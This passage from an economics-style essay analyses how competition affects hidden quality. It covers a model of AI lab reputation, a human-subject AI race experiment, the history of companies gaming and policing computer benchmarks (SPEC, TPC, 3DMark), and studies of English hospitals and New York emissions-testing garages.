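A growing firm needs a smaller premium because it has more to lose later. If the lab's profits grow by 5% a year, the minimum premium falls from 5% to about 2.4%. AI labs are growing quickly, so their present profits may understate how much they would lose from a scandal.

Competition can also strengthen the check by giving customers somewhere else to go. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm that cheats loses all its customers, but a firm without close rivals might keep most of them. The next table varies the share of profit that the lab loses, with the saving still at $5 million and the discount rate at 10%.

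| Market | Honest profit per year | Share lost after detection | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $20 million | 20% | 12.5% |
| Several rivals, high prices | $10 million | 100% | 5% |
| Several rivals, prices near cost | $1 million | 100% | 50% |

With these invented figures, reputation works best when customers can easily switch but prices are still well above cost. This pattern resembles the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation, though for a different reason.

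A legal minimum for quality makes honesty easier to sustain. Shapiro shows that it reduces what a firm can gain by cheating and the premium buyers have to pay. If a rule limited the saving from weaker testing to $2 million, the threshold would fall from 5% to 2% for the lab earning $10 million and from 50% to 20% for the one earning $1 million. But the minimum hurts buyers who would have preferred the cheaper product.

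### Taking chances from behind

In Lazear and Rosen's model, contestants cannot choose how much luck is involved. If they could, the one behind would often want more of it. The lab that starts eight points behind has about an 8% chance of winning. Switching to a riskier method with the same average result but three times the standard deviation raises that chance to 26%. Even if the method also lowers its average score by two points, the lab wins 21% of the time. The leader has the opposite incentive, since a gamble puts its lead at risk.

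A lab that is behind might gamble on an unusual training method, but it might also gamble by releasing a model before testing it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that people in laboratory tournaments take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward. The results vary with the details of the contest, and few of the studies involved a repeated race in which going faster was also more dangerous, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed one.

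### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person represented a company racing for "technological supremacy" and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

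Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe one earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, the figures were 2 and 0.6. But unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

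Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. Their average earnings, in units of game money, would be as follows.

| Cap on risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a cap of 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, each player does best by matching the rival, so both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria, as in the race driven by fear of missing out. But the actual game allows more complicated plans. A player who makes one unsafe choice and then plays safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe, and wins at little risk, so always playing safe is not an equilibrium under any of the caps.

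Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

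The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Under that cap the unsafe share was higher, at 64%, and the difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison. It is not clear that the cap caused the difference, because the researchers collected the data for each cap at different times, and 69% of the people in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap had no significant effect.

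These regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They were exploratory, because the researchers chose them after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. In one version, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

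Copying is a plausible explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Two people who both like unsafe development will often choose it one after the other, even if neither is responding to the other. The regression that the researchers originally planned accounts for this by allowing each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. In that regression, the odds were only 1.3 times as high for somebody whose own last choice had been safe, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

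The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This effect was barely significant in the fullest regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). After participants had chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. Position is also hard to separate from behaviour in this game because unsafe choices put players ahead.

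The players' situation differed from that of an AI lab in several ways. They risked only their own winnings, while a lab can harm people outside the race, so in that respect they had more reason to be careful than a lab does. But a few pounds are much easier to gamble with than a company's future. The rules also made losing safer because only winners could suffer a setback, whereas an AI developer in third place can still release a model that causes an accident.

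The players also saw their rival's choice after every round. Labs see each other's release dates and scores but little of each other's testing, so they would have to guess whether a rival had cut back on it. With five labs instead of two, it is unclear whether each would copy the most careful rival, the least careful or the average.

Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can show how people behave in a race, but not whether the race made them less careful than they would have been alone. Testing that would require a group with no rival, or groups competing for prizes of different sizes.

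## Processor, database and graphics benchmarks from 1985: how scores were gamed and policed

Computer makers began competing for benchmark scores in the 1980s. They kept finding ways to raise their scores without improving performance on real work, and the industry spent decades writing rules to prevent it. This happened in a market that should have suited competition by score, because speed is much easier to measure than a safety margin and many buyers were experts.

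### Claims without a referee

Makers of early workstations advertised how many million instructions per second their machines could run. The figures were hard to compare because one instruction can do far more work on one type of processor than on another. In *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit likens such comparisons to comparing Latin and Greek.

Many vendors turned to Dhrystone, a small test program from 1984. It spent much of its time copying a 30-character string, so compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions, could be written to raise the score by speeding up that copying. Mashey (1995), in a series of online posts beginning with *gcc as benchmark?*, describes a compiler that padded the string to 32 characters so that four instructions could copy all of it. The machine's Dhrystone score was 30 to 40% higher than expected, but the trick rarely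 worked in other programs. A second version of Dhrystone defeated some of these tricks, yet many companies were still quoting the first version more than five years later. Slater (1992) complained in an editorial on benchmarks that they did so because the first version gave higher scores.

Claims about database speed were also unreliable. In the mid-1980s, vendors used a test called TP1, which imitated a bank's cash machines but left out the network and the pauses while customers typed. On 1 April 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required vendors to state the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance, and 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. The simulated bank also had to grow with the claimed speed, so vendors couldn't claim thousands of transactions a second on a tiny database.

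DebitCredit was a much better test, but nobody enforced its rules. Vendors often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down and published the results anyway. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, compares DebitCredit's effect on bad benchmarking to Prohibition's effect on drinking.

The vendors were unhappy with this too, since each thought its rivals' claims were ruining everybody's credibility. If buyers disbelieve all scores, a company with a fast machine can't charge more for it. Rivals therefore had a common interest in policing scores, and in 1988 they founded two organizations to do it.

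On 10 August, the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to run database benchmarks. The TPC adopted two practices that it credits to Gray, who had introduced them in a 1987 test at the computer maker Tandem: a report disclosing every detail of the test, and an independent audit. In October, the workstation makers Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun formed what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to run processor benchmarks. By January 1990, SPEC had 16 members (Novak, 1990, *What is SPEC?*). Nearly all of them made computers or chips, though the chemical company DuPont, which bought computers, was an exception.

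### How SPEC computes a score

SPEC's first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs, most of them real applications such as a compiler and a circuit simulator. Four mainly used whole numbers ("integer" programs) and six mainly used decimals ("floating-point" programs). For each program, the tester divides its running time on a reference machine by its running time on the new machine. The first reference machine was the VAX 11/780, an old minicomputer. If a program takes 1,000 seconds on the VAX and 50 seconds on a new workstation, the workstation's ratio is 20.

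The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten ratios, which is the tenth root of their product:

score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₀)^(1/10)

Doubling the speed of any one program multiplies the score by 2^(1/10), or about 1.07. Dixit says SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it gives every program the same weight and keeps long-running programs from dominating. Equal weighting also means that an engineer who only wants a higher score should work on whichever program is easiest to speed up.

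Better software can raise a score because SPEC supplies its programs as source code, which each vendor compiles for its own machine. SPEC explains that the results therefore measure the processor, memory and compiler together.

### One program out of ten

The easiest program to speed up was matrix300, which only multiplied matrices. It spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. The matrices were too large for the cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data.

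Kuck & Associates sold a preprocessor called KAP, which rewrote programs before compilation. It split the matrix multiplication in matrix300 into blocks small enough to stay in the cache. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* gives results for an IBM workstation with and without this kind of rewriting. The rewriting made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, raising its ratio to 729.8. A similar program, nasa7, also improved, but the other eight programs hardly changed. Every program except matrix300 had a ratio between about 30 and 140.

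How much a speedup on one program raises the overall score depends on the kind of mean and the number of programs. Tech Monitor published all ten ratios for another machine, the DECsystem 5400, which scored 10.4 on matrix300. The table shows how the overall score would change if matrix300 ran exactly nine times as fast and nothing else changed.

| Measure | Original score | Score with faster matrix300 | Increase |
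|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, all ten programs | 11.8 | 14.7 | 25% |
| Geometric mean, six floating-point programs | 11.3 | 16.3 | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean, all ten programs | 11.9 | 20.3 | 70% |

The geometric mean limited the distortion, but a 25% increase was still large for one change. To get the same increase honestly by improving the whole suite evenly, a vendor would have had to make all ten programs 25% faster.

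Whether this was cheating is debatable. Brian Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, calls the technique an important advance in compilers, and customers who multiplied large matrices did benefit. He objects that matrix300 counted for too much, so the score exaggerated how much the technique would help typical programs. By that reasoning, the fault lay mainly in SPEC's choice of program. KAP was not a "benchmark special", meaning a feature meant mainly to raise a test score.

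Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, says that compiler writers raised the next suite's overall integer score by 20% by targeting a few lines in one program, eqntott. Since that suite had six integer programs, eqntott must have become about three times as fast (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). Intel's version of the optimization apparently also contained an error that the benchmark's data didn't reveal. Another engineer, Cliff Click, argued that the general technique would be useful for processing images, but he agreed that compilers applied it only to code that closely matched eqntott.

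Mashey offers a scale for judging such cases. Using a benchmark to find weaknesses in a compiler is good, because customers' programs get faster too. It is worse to add an optimization that helps almost nothing except the benchmark, and worse still to make the compiler recognise the benchmark. Jack Dongarra wrote the Linpack benchmark, and one compiler searched source code for the name "DONGARRA" so that it could produce ideal code for that benchmark. The worst case is a compiler that produces wrong code that happens to pass the test.

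### Harder tests and mandatory baselines

SPEC dropped matrix300 in January 1992 and released a suite with 20 programs. Fourteen of them were floating-point programs, so a ninefold gain on one would raise the floating-point score by 17%, instead of the 44% possible in the old suite. SPEC also stopped combining integer and floating-point results. Programs now read their data from disk, because a compiler could do some of the calculations in advance if the numbers were in the source code.

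Slater reports that the score of IBM's fastest system fell 42%, from 160.9 on the old floating-point suite to 93.6 on the new one. Case reports a drop of only 17% for Sun's SPARCstation 2. The new programs account for some of the difference between suites, but Slater attributes the fall mainly to the removal of matrix300.

IBM continued to highlight a score from the old suite in its press releases. Sun quoted only the new suite for its next workstation. Slater praises this choice but points out that Sun had never gained as much from matrix300 as its rivals had. Competition can thus give some firms a selfish reason to support a better test. But the old numbers remained popular with vendors, and some quoted an overall score without the individual results that SPEC's licence required them to disclose.

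The 1995 suite addressed more of these problems. By then, some programs ran so fast that timing errors mattered. On the fastest machines, eqntott took three seconds, so an error of a quarter of a second changed its ratio by about 8%. SPEC dropped it and chose larger programs that each ran for more than 20 minutes on a new reference machine. Testers had to run every program at least three times and report the median.

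SPEC also made a baseline result mandatory. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* defines a baseline as a setup that the vendor would recommend to customers who want speed. It could use at most four compiler options, apart from any that a program needed to run. Case (1995), in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92*, adds that testers had to use the same options for every program in a suite. A vendor could also publish a "peak" result with special settings for each program. Readers could compare the two results to see how much of the speed came from tuning that most customers would never do.

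To stop vendors from quoting old scores, SPEC decided to label results from the 1992 suite obsolete from March 1996 and stop publishing them after September.

SPEC has replaced its suites more slowly since then, releasing new ones in 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The 2006 suite repeated the matrix300 problem. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) found in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* that one of its programs, libquantum, influenced the overall score far more than any other. Vendors had 11 years to benefit from this before SPEC left libquantum out of the next suite. The current suite, which SPEC (2026) released in May, has 52 benchmarks and more than twice as much code as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite*. Long programs with varied code are harder to game, but they take longer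 to select and adapt to many kinds of machine, which may help explain the slower pace.

### The database contest

The TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second. The highest ever was 3,692, about 112 times as many.

Shanley, who worked for the TPC, says that real performance did not rise by that much. Hardware and software did get faster, and vendors fixed faults in their products that the benchmark had exposed. But the first result came from a system that nobody had tuned carefully, and vendors later learned from each other how to get the best score.

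Because the TPC required vendors to publish prices along with speeds, buyers could separate out one more cause of the higher scores, the size of the system. The first system cost $25,500 for each transaction per second, or about $840,000 in total. The record holder cost $4,873 for each, or about $18 million. It was 112 times as fast but cost 21 times as much, so speed per dollar rose by a factor of 5.2. That figure still includes some gamesmanship, but it is much closer than the 112-fold increase to what a customer with a fixed budget might have seen.

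Vendors complained about each other's results as soon as they could read the disclosure reports. In 1990 and 1991, the TPC set up a procedure for these complaints. Anybody could challenge a result before a technical board, which investigated and made a recommendation. All the TPC's members then voted, and if they found a serious violation, the TPC removed the result from its official list. It also adopted rules for advertising and fined companies for major violations.

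None of this covered a product that followed every written rule but had a feature built for the test, known as a benchmark special. In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding such a feature to its database software. It said that a typical customer would not use the option, called "discrete transactions", and that its only purpose was to inflate TPC-A results. Oracle replied that it had obeyed the specification, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point.

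That September, the TPC added Clause 0.2 to the specification, banning anything whose primary purpose was to improve results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The clause took effect in June 1994. By October, Oracle had withdrawn all its affected results instead of testing the option against the new rule. The TPC never decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special, so it is still unclear how much they inflated Oracle's scores.

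Clause 0.2 requires a judgement about purpose, which is harder than checking whether 90% of transactions finished within two seconds. But the clause also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of forbidden methods would need updating each time engineers found a new trick.

Later in 1993, the TPC also began to require that a certified auditor approve each result before publication. Until then, a rival could challenge a score only after the vendor had advertised it. Suppose an inflated score brings in $20 million of extra orders before the TPC removes it. The vendor still gains unless customers cancel or the fine exceeds its profit on those orders. If an auditor rejects the score before publication, it brings in no orders. Shanley says the auditors stopped most bad results, although members continued to challenge some of the published ones.

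### Drivers that recognised the test

In the graphics market, small companies and magazines policed benchmark scores. Graphics cards depend on a driver, the software that passes a game's instructions to the card. The driver's maker can change what the card draws as well as how fast.

In 2001, reviewers commonly judged graphics cards by how many frames per second they drew in the game Quake III. The website HardOCP changed the game's name in its code to "Quack" and found that ATI's new card, the Radeon 8500, ran slower, by about 15% according to Slashdot (2001), and drew sharper pictures. ATI's driver had been detecting the game's name and reducing the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of work with two tasks would predict this, since reviewers published frame rates and paid less attention to picture quality.

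The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defends ATI, arguing that players could hardly see the difference without enlarging the picture to four times its normal size, and that reviewers should not have relied so heavily on one game. The first point is fair, but players could have chosen lower quality themselves, and ATI told nobody about the change until challenged. The second is a good criticism of the test, but it does not make the published comparison more accurate.

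ATI replaced the driver within about three weeks. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that its pictures now matched those of Nvidia's competing card and that the two cards' speeds differed by less than 4%. The card was competitive without the trick, so ATI had risked its reputation for a fairly small advantage. But with cards this close, a few per cent could decide which one a reviewer placed first.

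The next dispute was over 3DMark03, a graphics benchmark from Futuremark that moves a camera along a fixed path through several scenes. People with a developer's version could steer the camera freely, and they noticed that parts of the sky were missing on Nvidia cards. Nvidia's driver had detected the scene and cut off the sky just beyond what the standard path showed, to reduce the card's work.

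Futuremark's *Audit Report* (23 May 2003) identifies eight such mechanisms. Futuremark tested for them by making trivial changes to its code, such as swapping two storage locations, which left the workload the same but stopped the driver from recognising the test. One Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is how far the old score exceeded the new one. An ATI card's score fell by 1.9%. According to The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI admitted that it had adjusted its driver for the test and promised to remove the adjustments.

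Less than two weeks after the audit, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint statement calling Nvidia's driver "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". The technical argument was that different graphics chips work best with different code. Nvidia's chips could calculate with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, for example, while ATI's used 24-bit numbers. This might justify replacing some of the benchmark's calculations with versions suited to Nvidia's chips, but not cutting off the sky outside a known camera path, which would have spoiled the picture as soon as a player turned around.

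### Who pays the referee

The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggests Futuremark couldn't risk antagonising a company as large as Nvidia. Graphics card makers helped pay for 3DMark through a membership programme, which Nvidia had already left. The statement also came after talks between the companies, so lawyers may have had as much influence as money. Either way, Futuremark withdrew its accusation without publishing new measurements to contradict the audit.

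Futuremark conceded less than the joint statement implied. It had released a new version of 3DMark03 with the audit, and that version blocked the eight mechanisms. In September, after months of talks with the main manufacturers, Futuremark (2003) published rules that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark and banned all optimizations specific to it. The joint statement had called Nvidia's changes "application specific", which was the kind of optimization these rules banned.

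SPEC and the TPC also depend on the companies they judge, which pay membership dues and write the rules. But the members are rivals, so if one vendor's trick raises its score, the others look worse and have a reason to object. No single member can easily bring the organisation down by leaving, either. Nvidia and ATI, by contrast, were the two leading makers of graphics cards, and a benchmark that either rejected would have been much less useful.

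A body run by vendors may still choose a test that makes all their products look better. In 1990, some TPC members wanted a second benchmark without the network and terminals of TPC-A. Opponents warned that this would produce artificially high speeds at artificially low prices. The supporters, who included makers of servers and database software, won the vote. They argued that the new test, TPC-B, was closer to what their customers bought. That may have been true, but TPC-B also gave them better results. Market analysts and users never accepted it as widely as TPC-A.

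Outsiders exposed several of the worst cases. Consultants accused Oracle, and journalists caught ATI and Nvidia. Rivals found others. Mashey credits people at Motorola and IBM, both competitors of Intel, with finding the eqntott error. An independent referee therefore helps make scores trustworthy, but it also helps if other people can check the results and gain something by exposing a bad one.

### An Intel compiler after 35 years of rules

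By January 2024, SPEC had ruled against an Intel compiler that contained an optimization for one program in the 2017 suite, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC found that the optimization relied on advance knowledge of the program's code and data and had "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped accepting results that used the optimization and attached a note to existing ones.

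Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results received the note. It cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. The suite has ten integer programs, so xalancbmk would have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4).

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with nearly identical processor designs. The newer server, which had faster chips and a compiler without the optimization, did better on nine of the ten programs but clearly worse on xalancbmk.

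A 9% gain is much smaller than the distortion from matrix300, which suggests that larger suites and stricter rules had helped. But SPEC acted late, after Intel had removed the optimization from its newer compiler, and most of the marked results were for the previous generation of chips. One server maker's result had been public since April 2023. SPEC reviews results before publishing them, but a submission can follow all the rules for running the test and still use a compiler optimization that reviewers would notice only by studying the compiled code.

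The marked results also came from many computer makers that had simply used the compiler recommended for Intel chips, and some may not have known about the optimization. A rule that punished only deliberate cheating would have left their scores in place with no warning to buyers.

### How much of the speed was real

Computers did become much faster during these contests. According to Case, the fastest workstations were 40 to 60 times as fast as the VAX in 1992 and 300 to 500 times as fast in 1995. The midpoints of those ranges give an eightfold rise in about three years. If the eqntott trick accounted for 20% of the later scores, the rise would still have been more than sixfold. There may have been other tricks, but they would have had to be enormous to explain most of the rise.

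Changes in the hardware support the same conclusion, and compiler tricks can't inflate these figures. Wang and colleagues report that the average clock speed of tested machines rose from 319 megahertz in results for the 1995 suite to 2,571 megahertz in those for the 2017 suite, while the average number of processor cores rose from one to more than 16.

The benchmarks' contribution to this progress is harder to measure. Chips would have improved without SPEC, because manufacturers were learning to make smaller transistors and customers wanted faster machines. Shanley says the TPC's tests accelerated some improvements in software, and Mashey conjectures that SPEC encouraged better compilers. Both helped run these organisations, and neither could observe how the industry would have developed without the benchmarks. Their claims are more convincing for particular improvements, such as vendors'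 fixes for database faults that a test had exposed, than for the overall growth in speed.

The benchmarks probably directed engineering effort more than they increased it. When vendors competed on Dhrystone, engineers worked on copying a 30-character string faster, but competition on large, real programs put more of that effort into improvements customers could use. SPEC also says that chip designers run its programs on simulated processors to test whether a new idea would help.

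Buyers made this easier because many of them bought computers regularly and could run their own programs on a machine before ordering more. They could also read the individual ratios behind a SPEC score, so a company that never multiplied matrices could ignore matrix300. Graphics card buyers had less expertise on average, but reviewers tested every new card for them.

Rivals could also check results, since they had the source code or a full disclosure report, and they knew where to look because they were tempted to inflate their own scores in the same ways. Before 1988, they could only respond to an inflated claim with one of their own. The TPC then gave them a procedure for acting on what they found.

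False scores also did little damage. If a company needs the power of ten servers with a SPEC score of 100, but the score is 25% too high, it will have to buy two or three more servers. The loss falls mainly on the buyer, who soon notices it and can choose another supplier next time. A driver or a benchmark is even easier to correct, as ATI and Futuremark showed. The system could therefore work reasonably well without preventing every false score.

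Mistakes in this industry can also do harm. In April 2026, UL Solutions, which owns 3DMark, removed two gaming phones from the benchmark's rankings because they detected the test by name and switched to a faster mode. *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports scores up to 24% higher than in a renamed copy of the test. UL Solutions also measured temperatures above 50°C on parts of the phones' surface and advised owners not to run its stress tests. The manufacturer replied that it regards a benchmark as a measure of potential performance under heavy load, according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). It had let the phones run hotter than they would in normal use to get a higher score. Chip makers have had more serious problems that speed tests don't measure, including design errors that led to recalls and security flaws that went unnoticed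 for years.

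## Rivalry and the quality that scores left out, 1991 to 2025

A buyer misled by a false benchmark score usually gets a slower product than expected. The stakes are higher when rivals neglect whether a chip works, whether a patient survives or how much pollution a car emits. Economists have measured how competition affected several qualities of this kind, and found that it improved them in some cases and worsened them in others.

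### A processor that lasted four weeks

In 1999, Intel and AMD were racing to sell the PC processor with the highest clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second. Intel had not planned to go beyond 733 megahertz until 2000. When AMD reached 750, Intel released its own 750-megahertz Pentium III early and announced an 800-megahertz version before it could supply many, according to *Intel Counters Athlon With Pentium III-800* (1999). It was already struggling to make enough working chips at 700 and 733 megahertz. The following March, Intel brought its one-gigahertz chip forward by several months but still lost to AMD by two days, as Diefendorff reports in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair* (2000).

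On 31 July 2000, Intel launched a 1.13-gigahertz Pentium III and called it the highest-performance PC processor in the world (Intel, 2000). It cost $990 and was scarce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Releases 1.13-Gigahertz Computer Chip*. Two reviewers soon found that it failed while running a standard benchmark and compiling the Linux operating system. Intel at first stood by the chip but later reproduced the failures (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*). It recalled the chip on 28 August, hours after AMD began shipping its fastest processor (Richtmyer, 2000, *Intel conducts chip recall*).

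Rivalry probably contributed to this failure. Intel said the errors occurred with certain software at certain voltages and temperatures, as one would expect of a chip running too close to its limits. A company with no rival at one gigahertz could have waited for a design with more margin. But chip makers also make mistakes without close competition. In 1994, when AMD's processors were well behind, Intel sold Pentiums that made errors in division, and replacing them cost it $475 million.

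Competition also helped limit the damage. Reviewers tested the new chip immediately because readers wanted to know whether Intel or AMD was ahead, and a crash is easy to notice. Krewell (2000) adds in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III* that Intel had shipped very few of the chips.

### Two flaws that nobody was looking for

Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws disclosed in January 2018, had been in processors for about two decades. Both exploit a technique that speeds up chips by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in its cache. A malicious program can make the processor fetch a memory location that depends on a secret, such as a password. By timing its own memory reads, the program can work out which location the processor fetched and infer the secret.

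Guessing ahead raised benchmark scores, and no speed test would have revealed the leak. Fixing the leak made the chips somewhat slower. In Intel's tests that month, recent PCs lost roughly 6 to 8% on a benchmark of office work. Servers lost 2% or less on most standard tests and 4% on a transaction test, but they slowed by 18% or more on some storage tests. These losses are small compared with the gains in speed since the 1990s, although they were a serious expense for companies with many servers.

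The flaws were not more common where rivalry was strongest, as they should have been if rivalry had caused them. Meltdown affected nearly all of Intel's processors from 1995 onward, whether AMD was level with Intel or far behind. AMD faced the same pressure for speed, but its chips were immune to Meltdown because they checked a program's permissions earlier. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and also IBM's mainframes, which had few direct rivals.

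A better explanation is that engineers believed discarded work left no useful trace. Competition rewarded them for speed and gave them little reason to question that belief, so it didn't prevent the flaws. It may also have delayed discovery of the flaws, if companies would otherwise have spent more looking for such problems, but there is no way to measure this.

### English hospitals that could bargain over price

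English hospitals allow a better test, because the government changed the rules of competition twice and researchers could compare deaths under each set of rules.

In 1991, the government created an "internal market" in the National Health Service (NHS). Local public bodies bought care from hospitals and could negotiate the price. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) used these changes to compare hospitals that had many rivals within 30 minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. If competition mattered, the gap between the two groups should have changed when the policy did.

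Propper and colleagues measured quality by the death rate among heart-attack patients. Ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't easily improve its death rate by attracting healthier people. In the version published in 2008, they found that competition shortened waiting times but raised heart-attack mortality. Purchasers could see waiting times but had little information about deaths. The researchers concluded that hospitals had improved the quality purchasers could observe at the expense of the rest, as the multitasking model predicts. The trade magazine Hospital Healthcare reported that the harm outweighed a 7% gain from better technology.

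The result depends on a single measure of clinical quality, and hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, which differ from the countryside in other ways. But the effect came and went with government policy, which a permanent difference between cities and the countryside would not explain.

### Why a fixed price changes the result

Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out in 1954 how much a firm should spend on quality. Suppose a hospital treats *q* patients at a price *p*, and each costs *c* to treat. It also spends a total of *S* on quality. Let *e* be the percentage by which patient numbers rise when *S* rises by 1%. That extra 1% costs 0.01·*S* and brings in additional profit of 0.01·*e*·*q*·(*p* − *c*). The hospital should keep spending until the two are equal, which gives

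*S* / (*p*·*q*) = *e*·(*p* − *c*)/*p*

The share of revenue that the hospital spends on quality thus equals patients' sensitivity to quality multiplied by the profit margin. If the hospital can also choose its price, its most profitable margin is 1/*k*, where *k* is the percentage by which patient numbers rise when the price falls by 1%.

If *e* is 0.2 and *k* is 2, the margin is 50% and the hospital spends 10% of its revenue on quality. New rivals make it easier for patients, or the organizations that pay for their care, to go elsewhere, so both sensitivities rise. If *e* rises to 0.3 and *k* to 4, the margin falls to 25% and quality spending falls to 7.5% of revenue. But if the government holds the margin at 50%, quality spending rises to 15%.

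The benefit disappears if buyers can't see quality, because *e* is then close to zero whatever the price. It also disappears if the government sets the price too low, because a hospital doesn't want more patients if it loses money on each one. In California, more competition for patients of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was associated with higher heart-attack mortality, possibly because Medicare's fixed prices were too low for these patients.

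### The same health service with fixed prices

In 2006, the English government required that patients have a choice of five hospitals. It also paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains. By then, patients and their doctors could compare published information about quality.

In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared how outcomes changed in areas where patients had many hospitals to choose from and in areas where they had few. Suppose deaths per 1,000 patients fall from 80 to 70 in the first group and from 80 to 74 in the second. Medical progress would probably affect both groups, so the researchers would attribute only the extra fall of four deaths to competition. Their data covered 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. They found that patients in the more competitive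 areas became less likely to die and had shorter stays, while the cost of treatment did not change.

The finding had political consequences because the government wanted to extend competition further. Bevan and Skellern, reviewing the research in the *BMJ*, questioned whether it supported that plan. A common objection is that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, so patient choice is unlikely to have saved them. Defenders reply that the same managers run the whole hospital, so competing for planned operations might improve emergency care too. This is plausible, but it makes heart-attack deaths an indirect measure of the care hospitals were competing to provide.

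The objection that something else changed in cities at the same time is harder to answer. For instance, new treatments for heart attacks may have reached areas with many hospitals first. Researchers can check whether the two groups were already diverging before 2006, but this would not reveal a change that coincided with the reform.

Propper worked on the studies of both periods, so the opposite findings are unlikely to come from opposite views about markets. The findings also fit the formula, but between the two reforms the government fixed prices, gave patients a choice and made more information public, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

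### Garages whose customers want a pass

A fixed price improves quality only if the customer wants quality. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Owners have to pay for repairs if their car fails, so most want it to pass even if it pollutes too much. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

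In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the following year if their car had failed. Losing a driver could be expensive. Servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross profit.

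Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, model and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 7% of cars failed, one more rival turned about one failure in 79 into a pass. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six rivals.

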